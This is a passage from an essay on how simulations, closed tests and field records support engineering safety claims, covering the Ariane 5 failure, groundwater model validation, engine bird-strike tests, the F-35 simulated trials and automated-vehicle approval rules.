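Parke's example of an experiment uncovering a hidden mechanism is Barbara McClintock's discovery, while studying the mottled patterns of maize, that genes can move along a chromosome. Her simulation example is Sugarscape, in which simple agents on a grid look for the nearest rich patch of sugar, move there and consume it. These rules produce migrations and unequal distributions of wealth, and Sugarscape's creator, Joshua Epstein, was surprised that such simple rules were enough. Sugarscape is the weaker example because Epstein wrote the rules himself and learned what followed from them, whereas McClintock found a mechanism that nobody had described. Parke allows that studies of material systems are arguably much better at uncovering mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals.

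Avida is a stronger case, but it may not be a case of simulation in the relevant sense. The researchers wanted to know how these digital organisms would evolve, and they ran those same organisms, just as an engineer tests the program she is going to sell. If they had used the organisms to represent bacteria, the result would have shown only that bacteria might evolve in a similar way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Adrian Currie as defending Morgan, but his article *The argument from surprise* (2018) partly supports both sides. He calls an investigation potentially productively surprising if its results can conflict with well-founded expectations about a wide range of subjects. This can happen when people test their theories against new observations, usually in experiments, or when they spell out and combine different parts of what they know, often in simulations. Both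 methods can therefore surprise, though typically for different reasons. In *The Value of Surprise in Science* (2023), French and Murphy extend the discussion to thought experiments and derivations on paper, and find that Morgan's contrast between surprising and confounding does not fit these well.

In the braking tests, the simulated crash at a friction coefficient of 0.8 could surprise engineers who had not worked out what their equation implied, but the controller's delay could surprise them only when they ran the real device. As Parke points out, surprise does not justify a conclusion in either case, and people who test a hypothesis use controls to prevent surprises.

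### Ariane 5, flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure its movement and orientation. The units, one active and one backup, had identical hardware and software, and the software came largely from the older Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large. The resulting error shut down the backup unit and, a moment later, the active one.

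Before the flight, engineers had tested the guidance system in a simulated flight, with software modules in place of the real inertial units. The modules supplied the measurements that working units would have given, which built into the test the assumption that the units would work. The units had passed their own qualification tests, but nobody had run them through the countdown and trajectory of Ariane 5. The board found that engineers could have done this on the ground, by rotating a unit on a turntable and supplying artificial signals in place of the acceleration, and that such a test would have exposed the fault.

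This case fits Roush's conditions well. The question was determinate, the answer depended on something the testers did not have in mind, and a unit on the turntable would have been the same kind as those in the rocket. The unit would have shut down whether or not the engineers suspected that particular conversion.

Unlike the structure of the atom, however, the fault was visible in the code, where the programmers had protected some similar conversions but not this one. A simulation that ran the unit's actual software, instead of a stand-in for its output, could also have revealed it. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running that software on a computer with the flight's trajectory data. This is a difficulty for the materiality thesis, because they needed the unit's program but none of its gyroscopes or accelerometers, and a copy of a program is as good an instance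 of its kind as the original.

Testing the real unit would have revealed the fault before launch only if the engineers had fed it Ariane 5's trajectory. On an Ariane 4 trajectory, the unit would have passed because the number would have stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 had never flown, so the engineers could have got its trajectory only from a simulation.

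## Closed tests and open conditions of use

The Ariane case shows that engineers can run the real system and still draw the wrong conclusion if they run it under the wrong conditions. The Ariane engineers could have worked out the right conditions from the rocket's planned trajectory, but no carmaker has such a description of the traffic its cars will meet. A system is closed if the influences that matter are fixed or known, and open if influences that nobody has listed can enter. Tests are usually more closed than the conditions of use, and people disagree about how far a closed test can support a claim about open conditions.

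### Why nobody can prove a model of nature true

In the early 1990s, US officials had to judge whether radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay out of the groundwater for thousands of years. They could not wait that long to find out, so they relied on computer models. The Department of Energy counted a model as validated if it "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can establish this for any model of a natural system.

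A model's prediction says that a result will follow if the assumptions hold and nothing else interferes. Everyday statements can be conditional in the same way. For example, a writer says that she will stay home tomorrow and work on an article if it rains. It rains all day, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was honest but incomplete, since it left out everything that might interfere. People can be certain that nothing else will interfere only in logic and mathematics, because there they fix the meaning of every symbol themselves.

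Models of nature cannot reach this certainty. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through each block of rock, and the blocks may be kilometres wide. Hydrologists measure this at a few points and on a much smaller scale. To know it everywhere, they would have to dig up the whole region. The measurements also depend on assumptions about the instruments. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes later distinguished three places where a model is open: the choice of what to include, the equations, and the input values. Adding factors may make the model more realistic, but each one brings its own equation and uncertain values.

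When such a model disagrees with observations, modellers face the problem named after Duhem, since any of the assumptions could be at fault. Oreskes and colleagues think agreement leaves them worse off, because different models can produce the same output. A textbook case shows how much can depend on this. Two parallel rivers stand at the same height h₀, a distance L apart. Rain seeps into the land between them at a rate w, and the ground conducts water with conductivity K. In the standard simplified model, the height h of the groundwater at a distance x from one river is given by

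h² = h₀² + (w/K) × x(L − x)

The predicted water level depends on w and K only through their ratio, w/K, so a modeller who doubles both predicts the same level in every well. But in the doubled model, twice as much water flows through the ground, so a pollutant that would have taken 50 years to reach the river takes 25. More readings of the water level cannot show which model is right.

Errors can also cancel, as they did for the engineer whose wrong friction value and coarse time steps together gave the right stopping distance on a damp road. Oreskes and colleagues stress that modellers often cannot tell when this has happened.

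Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observation can only partly confirm a model. If a writer stays home whenever it rains, finding her at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because she may also stay in on a sunny day. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the same logical mistake. Successful predictions do make it more probable that the model is sound, especially if they are numerous and come from varied conditions. Oreskes and colleagues would therefore describe a model's fit as good, fair or poor, and drop the word "validated". They think models are mainly useful for exploring what would happen under different assumptions and for finding out which measurements are most needed.

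The logical argument alone shows less than it seems to, because it applies to every general claim about the world, including the claim that brakes will slow cars tomorrow. The follow-up studies that the article cites in a note are more worrying. Hydrologists went back to models that had matched past data and compared their predictions with what had happened since. A 1992 review covered five such studies, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Some were based on a mistaken understanding of the site, and in other cases conditions had changed in ways the modellers had not foreseen. Five studies are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that a good match with past data is weak evidence that a model will predict accurately when the system can change.

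### Fitness for a stated purpose

Many engineers would reply that nobody asked them for proof. The hydrologists Ghislain de Marsily, P. Combes and P. Goblet wrote in 1992 that they "do not want certainty" and would be content with engineering confidence. C. F. Tsang proposed validating a model for a particular process, site or range of conditions. A planning report for Yucca Mountain required only that a model be adequate for a given purpose. Validation in this sense means fitness for a stated use, which is also what approval rules that accept simulation results generally require.

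Oreskes and colleagues answer that someone still has to decide what counts as adequate. At Yucca Mountain the stated purpose was to show compliance with federal regulations, and a model can be fit for that purpose even if the regulations are too weak. Tsang himself allowed that if no model could predict a quantity accurately enough, one might have to change the performance criterion to something more plausible. If people adjust the purpose until the model meets it, the model's fitness for that purpose gives the public little protection.

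Engineers are right to call a simulation validated when it is accurate enough for its stated purpose, even if nobody can prove it true. A program that predicts stopping distances on dry asphalt to within half a metre is accurate enough to decide whether a car will stop two metres short of an obstacle there. But that purpose covers only dry asphalt. Someone still has to find out how often the cars will drive on other surfaces, and what they will do then.

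The reply also works better for some claims than for others. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, considers a version from the historians of technology Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant, who say that engineers look for what is useful and that most of what they build works most of the time. Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering but thinks it doesn't hold when engineers claim that a system will almost never fail, because then even slight doubts about their tests and models matter.

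A short calculation supports him. Suppose a model implies one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The engineer is 99.9% sure of the model, but if it has left something out, the rate might be 10⁻⁵ per hour. Her expected rate is then about 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times what the model implies. Nearly all of it comes from the 0.1% chance that the model is wrong. That chance would hardly have mattered if she had claimed only that the system fails less than once in a thousand hours.

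### Laboratories are closed too

Experiments, like simulations, are closed. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar argued in *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975) that scientists need experiments because nature is open. Outside the laboratory many mechanisms act at once, so events rarely follow one another in strict patterns. An experimenter shuts out every mechanism except the one she is studying, and so helps to produce the regular pattern she observes. Bhaskar concluded that a law of nature describes what a mechanism tends to do. The mechanism keeps acting outside the laboratory even where other influences hide its effect, just as gravity still pulls on a leaf that the wind is carrying upwards.

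The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that regular behaviour usually comes from a "nomological machine", a stable arrangement of parts that is shielded from disturbance. She borrows an example from Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a banknote across a square in Vienna. Physicists can predict precisely how a coin falls in a vacuum but not where the note will land, and Cartwright doubts that physics must have a model for every such case. Bhaskar would expect the mechanism found in the laboratory to operate in the square as well, whereas Cartwright wants evidence for each new kind of setting.

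Both views lead to the same caution about the braking controller. On black ice it will still send the braking command, but whether the car stops also depends on the ice.

Even a laboratory is a closed system only if the experimenters are right about what they have shut out. Oreskes compares this with a card game, which people often call a closed system because they know every card in the deck, though they can calculate the odds only if nobody is cheating. AI developers have similarly assumed that tests were isolated when the tests could in fact reach live systems.

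There are therefore two scales, one for how much of the system is real and one for how far unlisted influences can enter.

| Test | What is real | What can enter without the engineers choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| All-software run | Only the program | Nothing about cars or roads |
| In-the-loop test | The controller | Whatever the controller brings with it, such as its delay |
| Test track | The car and the road surface, with a dummy as obstacle | Also quirks of this car and track, and weather within the permitted range |
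| Public traffic | Cars, drivers and roads | Anything that happens on those roads |

The two scales rise together in these four tests, but they can vary independently. If the manufacturer installs the new controller in customers' cars and connects it to the sensors but not to the brakes, it only records when it would have braked. The traffic is fully open, but every stop is still a prediction. On the bench, the engineers can send the controller artificial signals for rain, low sun and a child behind a parked van. This gives it far more variety than the track, but the test remains closed because it contains only situations that somebody thought of.

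### Real engines and dead birds

The bird-strike test that aircraft engine makers run is one of the best examples of a test that is real and closed. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new engine type, engineers fix an engine to an outdoor stand, run it at maximum climbing speed and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the rules at the time, which required the engine to take a single bird of four pounds (eight for very large engines), a volley of eight birds of one and a half pounds each, and a volley of sixteen birds of three ounces each. The engine failed if it caught fire, threw pieces of blade through its housing, or kept running when the engineers tried to shut it down. After the volleys, it had to keep at least three quarters of its power and run for five more minutes.

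The engine, the birds and the damage are real, but the testers have to decide which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them, and critics have disputed each choice. The rules fixed the weight of the birds but not the species, so testers often used chickens in place of gulls and ducks. Birds of equal weight differ in shape and density, which affects how much of the bird each blade hits at once. One MD-80 left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, many more than the sixteen small birds in the test. The rules did not require a volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, and its pilots had to land on the Hudson River.

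Testers cannot easily avoid such doubts by making the test harsher, because they must already know how engines fail to tell which test is harsher. The dispute over bird speed is an example. The cannon fired the birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the critical part of the blade, making the test easier. The Airline Pilots Association called this an unproven assumption.

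Downer calls this the problem of relevance. A test is useful only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of what matters. He still sees some value in the bird tests. Engines routinely swallow birds without trouble, and he doubts that anyone could build an efficient engine that survives a flock of geese. A pass shows that an engine can survive certain birds under certain conditions, but the claim that it will survive the birds near airports is a prediction, which pilots and airlines continue to test every day by flying.

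### A soil bacterium in jars

A closed test can also leave out whatever the harm would fall on. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, describes *Klebsiella planticola*, a common soil bacterium that researchers engineered to turn crop waste into alcohol. Farmers could have sold the alcohol and spread the leftover sludge, which would contain live bacteria, on their fields. On Downer's account, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first tested the bacterium in sterile soil, which contains no other organisms for it to affect. Researchers in Oregon then put it into living soil, and the wheat growing there died.

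The original study supports the second half of the story. In *Effects of Klebsiella planticola SDF20 on soil biota and wheat growth*, Holmes, Ingham and colleagues (1999) added either the engineered strain or its parent strain to small containers of sandy soil, half of which also held wheat. The wheat died and the tiny worms that feed on bacteria and fungi multiplied with the engineered strain, while the wheat given the parent strain lived. In soil without plants, neither strain affected the worms or the activity of the soil's own bacteria and fungi. A test in living soil without wheat would therefore have shown nothing alarming.

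The evidence for the first half is weaker. In *Good Intentions and Engineering Organisms that Kill Wheat*, Ingham (1999) wrote that the EPA often begins its tests with sterile soil, but she was writing about engineered organisms in general. When she described the required tests of this bacterium to a royal commission in New Zealand in 2001, she mentioned ducks, fish and water fleas. The contrast between sterile and living soil therefore describes this case poorly, but Downer's general point still holds, because a test on ducks cannot reveal that a bacterium kills wheat.

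In *Dr. Elaine Ingham's Testimony (Executive Summary) before the (New Zealand) Royal Commission*, Ingham (2001) drew a much broader conclusion from the jars. She claimed that the bacterium would probably have spread around the world after a single release and could have killed all land plants. She also said that the EPA had already approved it for field tests.

Walter, Berridge and Tribe disputed both claims in *Evidence in Rebuttal*, written on behalf of the Life Sciences Network. The network was a party to the dispute, and Beston (2001), in *GE parties fight to finish*, described it as an umbrella group of industry and scientists who support genetic engineering. The three scientists reported that US officials had no record of any such approval. They also pointed out that the study covered one variety of wheat in one kind of soil, with a very large dose of bacteria, and that the numbers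 of both strains fell a million-fold within eight weeks. Both sides put the alcohol in the soil at about 20 parts per million, but Ingham held that one part per million harms roots, while her critics put the harmful level at about 10,000.

According to Downer, Ingham withdrew the claim about formal approval and conceded that her fears went beyond what she had observed. Downer still finds it plausible that the bacterium could have done great damage. The steep fall in its numbers counts against a worldwide spread, although eight weeks in a jar cannot show how it would fare in a field. The jars were a better test than the ducks because they contained wheat, but they were closed too. Inferring a global catastrophe from them goes beyond the evidence in the same way as inferring safety from a test without plants. Holmes and colleagues had themselves asked for further work to find out how far their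 observations would hold outside the laboratory.

### What a record without failures can show

If a closed test may leave out something important, the obvious remedy is to test under the actual conditions of use and count the failures. Often there are none, and testers must then judge how much they can conclude from that.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that luck would have had a probability of only 5%:

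(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After a hundred clean runs on the test track, the engineers can exclude failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs would complete a hundred clean runs 99% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes it from a perfect one.

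Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

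Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. With 1.5 deaths expected in 275 million miles, their chance of having none would be only e^(−1.5), or 22%. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Developers can simulate such distances quickly, but a simulation without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for simulated roads.

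### How airliners became so reliable

Aircraft makers face a far stricter requirement. As Downer explains, the FAA demands that each safety-critical system on an airliner run for a billion hours on average before it fails. Testing a single system for that long would take over 114,000 years. By the 3/n rule, a billion hours without failure would only exclude failure rates above three per billion hours, so the test would have to last three times as long.

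Engineers therefore combine tests with calculation. If each of two components that back each other up has a probability of 0.0001 of failing during some period, the probability that both will fail is 0.0001², or one in 100 million, provided that they fail independently. Engineers can test for the first figure but not for the second. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so if one bird hits an engine, another is more likely to hit the second engine. If 1% of one component's failures have a cause that disables both, the probability of losing both is about one in a million, a hundred times what the simple calculation gives.

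Downer argues that such tests and calculations could never justify the FAA's confidence. Yet airliners are about as reliable as the FAA predicts. By figures he cites, someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

He explains this paradox by saying that the FAA does not really learn about a new airliner from its tests. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and adopt new materials or controls only after air forces have used them for decades. A new airliner therefore closely resembles older ones that have flown for many millions of hours, and the FAA mainly has to judge whether the changes could make it worse. Investigators also study each crash and near miss, and designers correct what they find. For example, airliners have oval windows because two De Havilland Comets broke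 up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed.

Concorde was the exception because its speed required new wings, new alloys and a higher cruising altitude, so the record of earlier airliners was little guide to its safety. It flew for 24 years without a fatal crash and had a reputation for safety, but only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. Even if none of those flights had crashed, the 3/n rule would have excluded only fatal crash rates above one in 17,000 flights, which is hundreds of times the usual risk. In July 2000 a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

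One crash is not much evidence either, but an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights would have only a 5% chance of crashing in 50,000, so Downer has good reason to say that Concorde was much less reliable than ordinary airliners. He thinks nuclear reactors have a similar problem, because there are too few of them, of too many designs, to build up a comparable record.

Downer probably undervalues tests. The service record of an old design applies to a new one only if the changes are harmless, and engineers need tests and analysis to find that out. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and pushed their noses down. The basic design had been in service for half a century, but that experience did not cover the new software. A long service record narrows what engineers have to test, but they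 can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Field tests are samples too

Like any argument from past use, the 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that future trials resemble past ones. A field test, which runs the real system in its conditions of use or close to them, meets these assumptions better than a track test. But every field test takes place on particular roads, at particular times of year and among particular drivers, so it covers only a sample of the conditions of use, and that sample may be biased.

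Suppose a self-driving car would cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on dry roads and 50 on ice. A developer who tests the car only in a warm, dry region will, with enough miles, conclude that it is about twice as safe as a human driver. If 2% of its miles in ordinary use are on ice, the true rate is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.49 deaths per 100 million miles, worse than the human rate of 1.09. More miles in the dry region would only make the developer more confident of the wrong figure. Some miles on ice would help much more. This is consistent with what Oreskes and colleagues argue, that varied tests confirm a model better than repeated ones.

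The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. Ten thousand cars with identical software may all misread the same new road marking, so their miles do not count as separate trials of how the software handles it. When the developer updates the software, the earlier miles are evidence for the new version only to the extent that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

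No test before release can show that these assumptions will hold, because they concern the future. Roads, weather and other drivers change, and people start using the system in ways its makers did not expect. Observation after release is therefore part of the test. It also produces evidence much faster than testing before release. A million cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year drive 275 million miles in about eight days.

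The people in and around those cars bear the risk of this part of the test, which is a reason to release a system in stages. After n miles without a death, the developer can rule out only death rates above 3/n per mile. If the next stage covers ten times as many miles, that record is still compatible with up to 10n × 3/n = 30 deaths in that stage, even if the roads and software stay the same. If the developer instead doubles the distance at each stage, the figure is six, and the developer can stop as soon as the first failures appear.

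## How engineers and regulators count simulation results

An authority that approves a system before release can't wait for hundreds of millions of failure-free miles or test the system in every condition. It has to decide which simulated results to accept and which real tests must accompany them. US defence law, European vehicle approval and US medical device regulation all include written policies on this.

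### A legal limit on simulation

Since 1989, Congress has required operational testing, meaning field tests under realistic combat conditions, before a major weapon enters full production. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not take such a weapon beyond "low-rate initial production" until the first round of these tests is complete. An assessment does not count as operational testing if it rests exclusively on computer modelling, simulation, or an analysis of requirements, engineering proposals, design specifications and other programme documents.

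The list groups simulation with paperwork, such as an engineer's analysis of a specification. Beisbart would probably agree with this grouping, because he holds that both work out what follows from things people already believe. Neither involves observing the weapon itself, which might behave in ways those people don't expect.

The section excludes only assessments based "exclusively" on such methods and sets no minimum share of live tests, so a campaign of ten flights and a thousand simulated missions would not fall under the exclusion. The safeguard against such a campaign is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards, the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The manufacturer's employees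 may not take part in the tests unless the Pentagon also plans to use them to operate or maintain the weapon in combat.

Simulation can still be useful under the rule. A main theme of the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) is that simulation is no substitute for operational testing, but the report also discusses how simulations can help to design such tests and evaluate their results. There is now some pressure to use more simulation. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Pentagon's test policies for its most expensive kinds of programme largely omit practices such as the use of digital twins, which are detailed models of one particular product. Recent legislation also establishes an alternative test pathway for new military capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*, so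 the traditional sequence may apply to fewer programmes in future.

### The F-35 in a simulated war

The F-35 fighter is the best-documented case of simulated trials that counted towards this legal requirement. Schmidt (2024), then the Pentagon's test director, told a House subcommittee that the evaluation of the aircraft's effectiveness included 89 open-air mission trials, 75 live weapon events and 64 mission trials in a simulator. About two fifths of the mission trials were simulated.

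On the test ranges, devices that imitate the signals of enemy radars stood in for air defences. The 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter in the office's annual report, explains that the remaining trials required dense, layered defences with the latest threat systems, which no open-air range could offer. The test teams therefore turned to a simulator.

The Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland, is described by AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, as a collection of networked simulators for pilots of different aircraft. Pilots sit in cockpits, while programs model the aircraft, its weapons, friendly forces and the enemy. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, supplies the model of that aircraft, which engineers call "F-35 in a box". The pilots are the real component. A pilot might misread a crowded display and fly into the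 range of a missile battery without anyone having programmed that mistake, but whether the battery would then have detected him is a prediction.

A government team took over the F-35 simulator project from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. It underestimated the work, and the completion date slipped by almost a year every year for six years. Most of the work remaining in 2021 was validation, in which the team compared the simulator's components, and then the whole simulator, with data from F-35 flight tests. GTRI, a research institute that helped with the analysis, notes that the flight data are noisier than the simulator's.

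That noise can hide errors in the simulator. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the simulated radar detects a target at 100 km, while the detection distance in real flights has a standard deviation of 10 km. The mean of four flights then has a standard error of 10/√4 = 5 km, so engineers can't reliably detect a simulator error smaller than about 10 km. With 16 flights, they could detect an error of about 5 km. A simulator can therefore agree with the flight data either because it is accurate or because there were too few flights to reveal its error.

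On 1 September 2023 the programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations", accepting it for this particular use. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 65 deficiencies known then, some in the model of the F-35 and others in the models of the battlefield and other forces. The test office examined the team's proposed workarounds, judged that the testing would be adequate, and let the trials begin. Pilots flew all 64 trials before the end of the month: 11 against attacking aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles, and 31 in which they attacked enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences together.

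Schmidt judged the whole test campaign adequate to evaluate the aircraft's overall mission capability in the scenarios and conditions that the test plans prescribed. The test office's conclusions about the aircraft's effectiveness are in a classified report of February 2024, and the 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* omits them. The law delayed the Pentagon's formal approval of full-rate production until March 2024, but it did little to keep untested aircraft from entering service. By then, "low-rate" production had gone on for nearly thirteen years, and manufacturers had built 628 aircraft for the US services by September 2023.

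### What the flight data could not validate

The comparison with flight tests can show that the simulated F-35 behaves like a real one. It can't show the same for the modelled enemy, because the newest enemy systems were missing from the test ranges where the data were collected. Engineers had to rely on other sources for whatever they knew about those systems. The trials therefore show how the missions go if the defences work as modelled, which is the conditional form that Beisbart recommends. The Pentagon may have excellent grounds for thinking that the defences do work that way, but outsiders can't check those grounds.

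The live trials revealed different kinds of problems. The Project On Government Oversight's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quotes from a heavily redacted copy of the classified report, which the group obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The group campaigns against government waste and wants Congress to have more power over production decisions, but the passages it quotes are the test office's own. Maintenance problems made it hard to fly four aircraft of one variant at once. The stealth features of the Air Force's version fell short of the required standard on every sortie. The gun missed its targets because of faults in its design and installation.

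A simulated F-35 has a worn stealth coating or a misaligned gun only if someone programs it in. In the live trials, testers could treat the aircraft as a black box, so they didn't need a theory of how coatings age. That left open which stealth properties the program should give the aircraft in the simulated trials. In its 2025 chapter, *F-35 Lightning II*, the test office DOT&E was still concerned that none of the services had measured the radar signature of F-35s in flight since the first round of tests ended.

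The programme had planned to use Lockheed Martin's other laboratories and simulations to reduce flight testing of new software. DOT&E reported in its 2021 chapter that the plan had failed so far because these facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets. The scored trials in Maryland supplemented a long series of flights, whereas the programme wanted these simulations to replace flights.

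### Accreditation for one use

The Pentagon tightened its rules after the F-35 trials. The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers any model whose results replace required live data. It permits the substitution when testers cannot obtain a threat, when a scenario is too large or too dangerous to stage, or when forces are unavailable.

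Accreditation applies to an intended use and a region of operating conditions, so a model that engineers validated for one purpose needs a new review for another. The organisation that runs the operational tests grants accreditation, not the manager who wants the weapon approved, and it must fix the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. This partly addresses the concern of Oreskes and colleagues that people will adjust the purpose until the model fits it, although determined programme staff can still weaken the criteria before they are fixed.

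The manual describes validation as a loop in which engineers commit to a prediction before a live test flight, compare it with what happens, and correct the model. Predicting a new result is a more severe test than matching old data, because nobody could have tuned the model to a result that did not yet exist.

Engineers have to repeat the validation whenever the aircraft changes. New F-35 software needs a matching model in the simulator, and they have to validate that model before any more scored trials. In 2024 DOT&E expected accreditation for the next version in fiscal year 2026. A year later it expected accreditation in fiscal year 2027, and called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for so few further models. Redoing the work is expensive but necessary, because new software can break functions that worked in earlier versions. According to the same DOT&E chapter, testers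 filed 17 deficiency reports on the new software during 2025, and many were about such functions.

### Automated driving: many simulated runs, a few real ones

In Europe and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and an independent technical service carries out or witnesses the tests. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020, was the first international approval rule for a system that drives without constant supervision. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and, after an amendment, up to 130 km/h.

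One of its requirements shows why manufacturers need simulation. Another car cuts into the lane ahead, driving more slowly. If the automated car closes in at a relative speed v and can brake at a, it needs a gap of v²/(2a) to avoid a collision. Dividing by v turns the gap into a time, v/(2a). The 2020 text sets a at 6 m/s², adds 0.35 seconds for the brakes to build up force, and requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision at the cut-in is greater than

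v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. At a closing speed of 10 m/s this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. Whether a given system really manages it may also depend on its own speed, on how sharply the other car swerves, and on what sort of vehicle it is. Twenty values each for speed, closing speed, gap and swerve make 160,000 combinations. A computer can work through them. A track team would need decades, and some of the runs would end in a crash.

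The regulation allows manufacturers to use simulation to verify their safety concept, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. They must show what the simulation covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and how well its results correlate with physical tests. Physical tests are still required. The technical service checks on a track whether the car keeps its lane, follows another vehicle, copes with a cut-in, and stops for an obstacle that appears when the car in front changes lane. The car is also assessed in real traffic.

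The European Union went further in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. An annex to it sets out how to judge the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the linked programs that model the sensors, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. The assessors look at five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and what risks come with relying on it.
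- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces measured data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound. This is largely verification.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

Usability matters because a toolchain has many settings, and someone who doesn't know that the camera model ignores low sun will draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate run. Philosophers who discuss single program runs seldom mention this, though Parker's notion of a simulation system covers it.

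Judging a simulation's accuracy is difficult because the result depends heavily on which physical tests the manufacturer compares it with. If the real and simulated cars both stop with ten metres to spare, the comparison reveals little, because the simulated car would also have stopped in time if its brakes had been much too good. Comparisons near the boundary between stopping and crashing are more informative. Ideally, the authority would choose them after the manufacturer had frozen the model, so that nobody could adjust it to fit.

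The same EU regulation gives an indicative acceptable rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/n rule would take thirty million hours without a death, which no test programme can achieve. Approval therefore has to rest on a combination of simulated runs, track tests, drives in traffic, an audit of how the company manages safety, and a duty to report what happens once the vehicles are in use. UN negotiators have worked on a wider regulation for automated driving that takes a similar approach.

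### The same tests in simulation and on the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim, Pant and colleagues (2020) investigated how often simulated and track tests agree. They used a full-sized automated car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, and built a digital copy of a Californian test site. In the simulator, a program varied a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, searching for cases in which the car came too close. The researchers then staged some of the safe and unsafe cases on the real track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

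On the track, 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe, but only 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe. The simulator was thus quite good at finding situations worth testing, though it raised a fair number of false alarms. False alarms use up track time, but people can die if the simulator passes a dangerous situation as safe, so the 6.7% of cases that were safe only in simulation matter more.

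It is also the less certain figure. Percentages like these can come from very few runs; one unsafe run in 15, for example, gives 6.7%. If that was the count, the true rate could be as high as 28%, which would still produce at most one unsafe run about one time in twenty. The rates depend on the simulator and on which cases the researchers chose to stage. With more borderline cases, the agreement would probably have been worse, so an engineer can't assume the 93.3% holds for a different scenario, let alone a different car.

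A newer study, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi et al., 2025), examines where the disagreement comes from. It used a small model vehicle with a real camera and laser scanner, and the vehicle's digital twin, to test two driving systems on indoor courses with obstacles. One system was built from separate modules and the other was a single trained network. Both were tested in four setups: in pure software, with the real vehicle moving while its sensors received simulated input, in a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and with everything real. These setups let the researchers separate errors in how the vehicle moves from errors in what it perceives.

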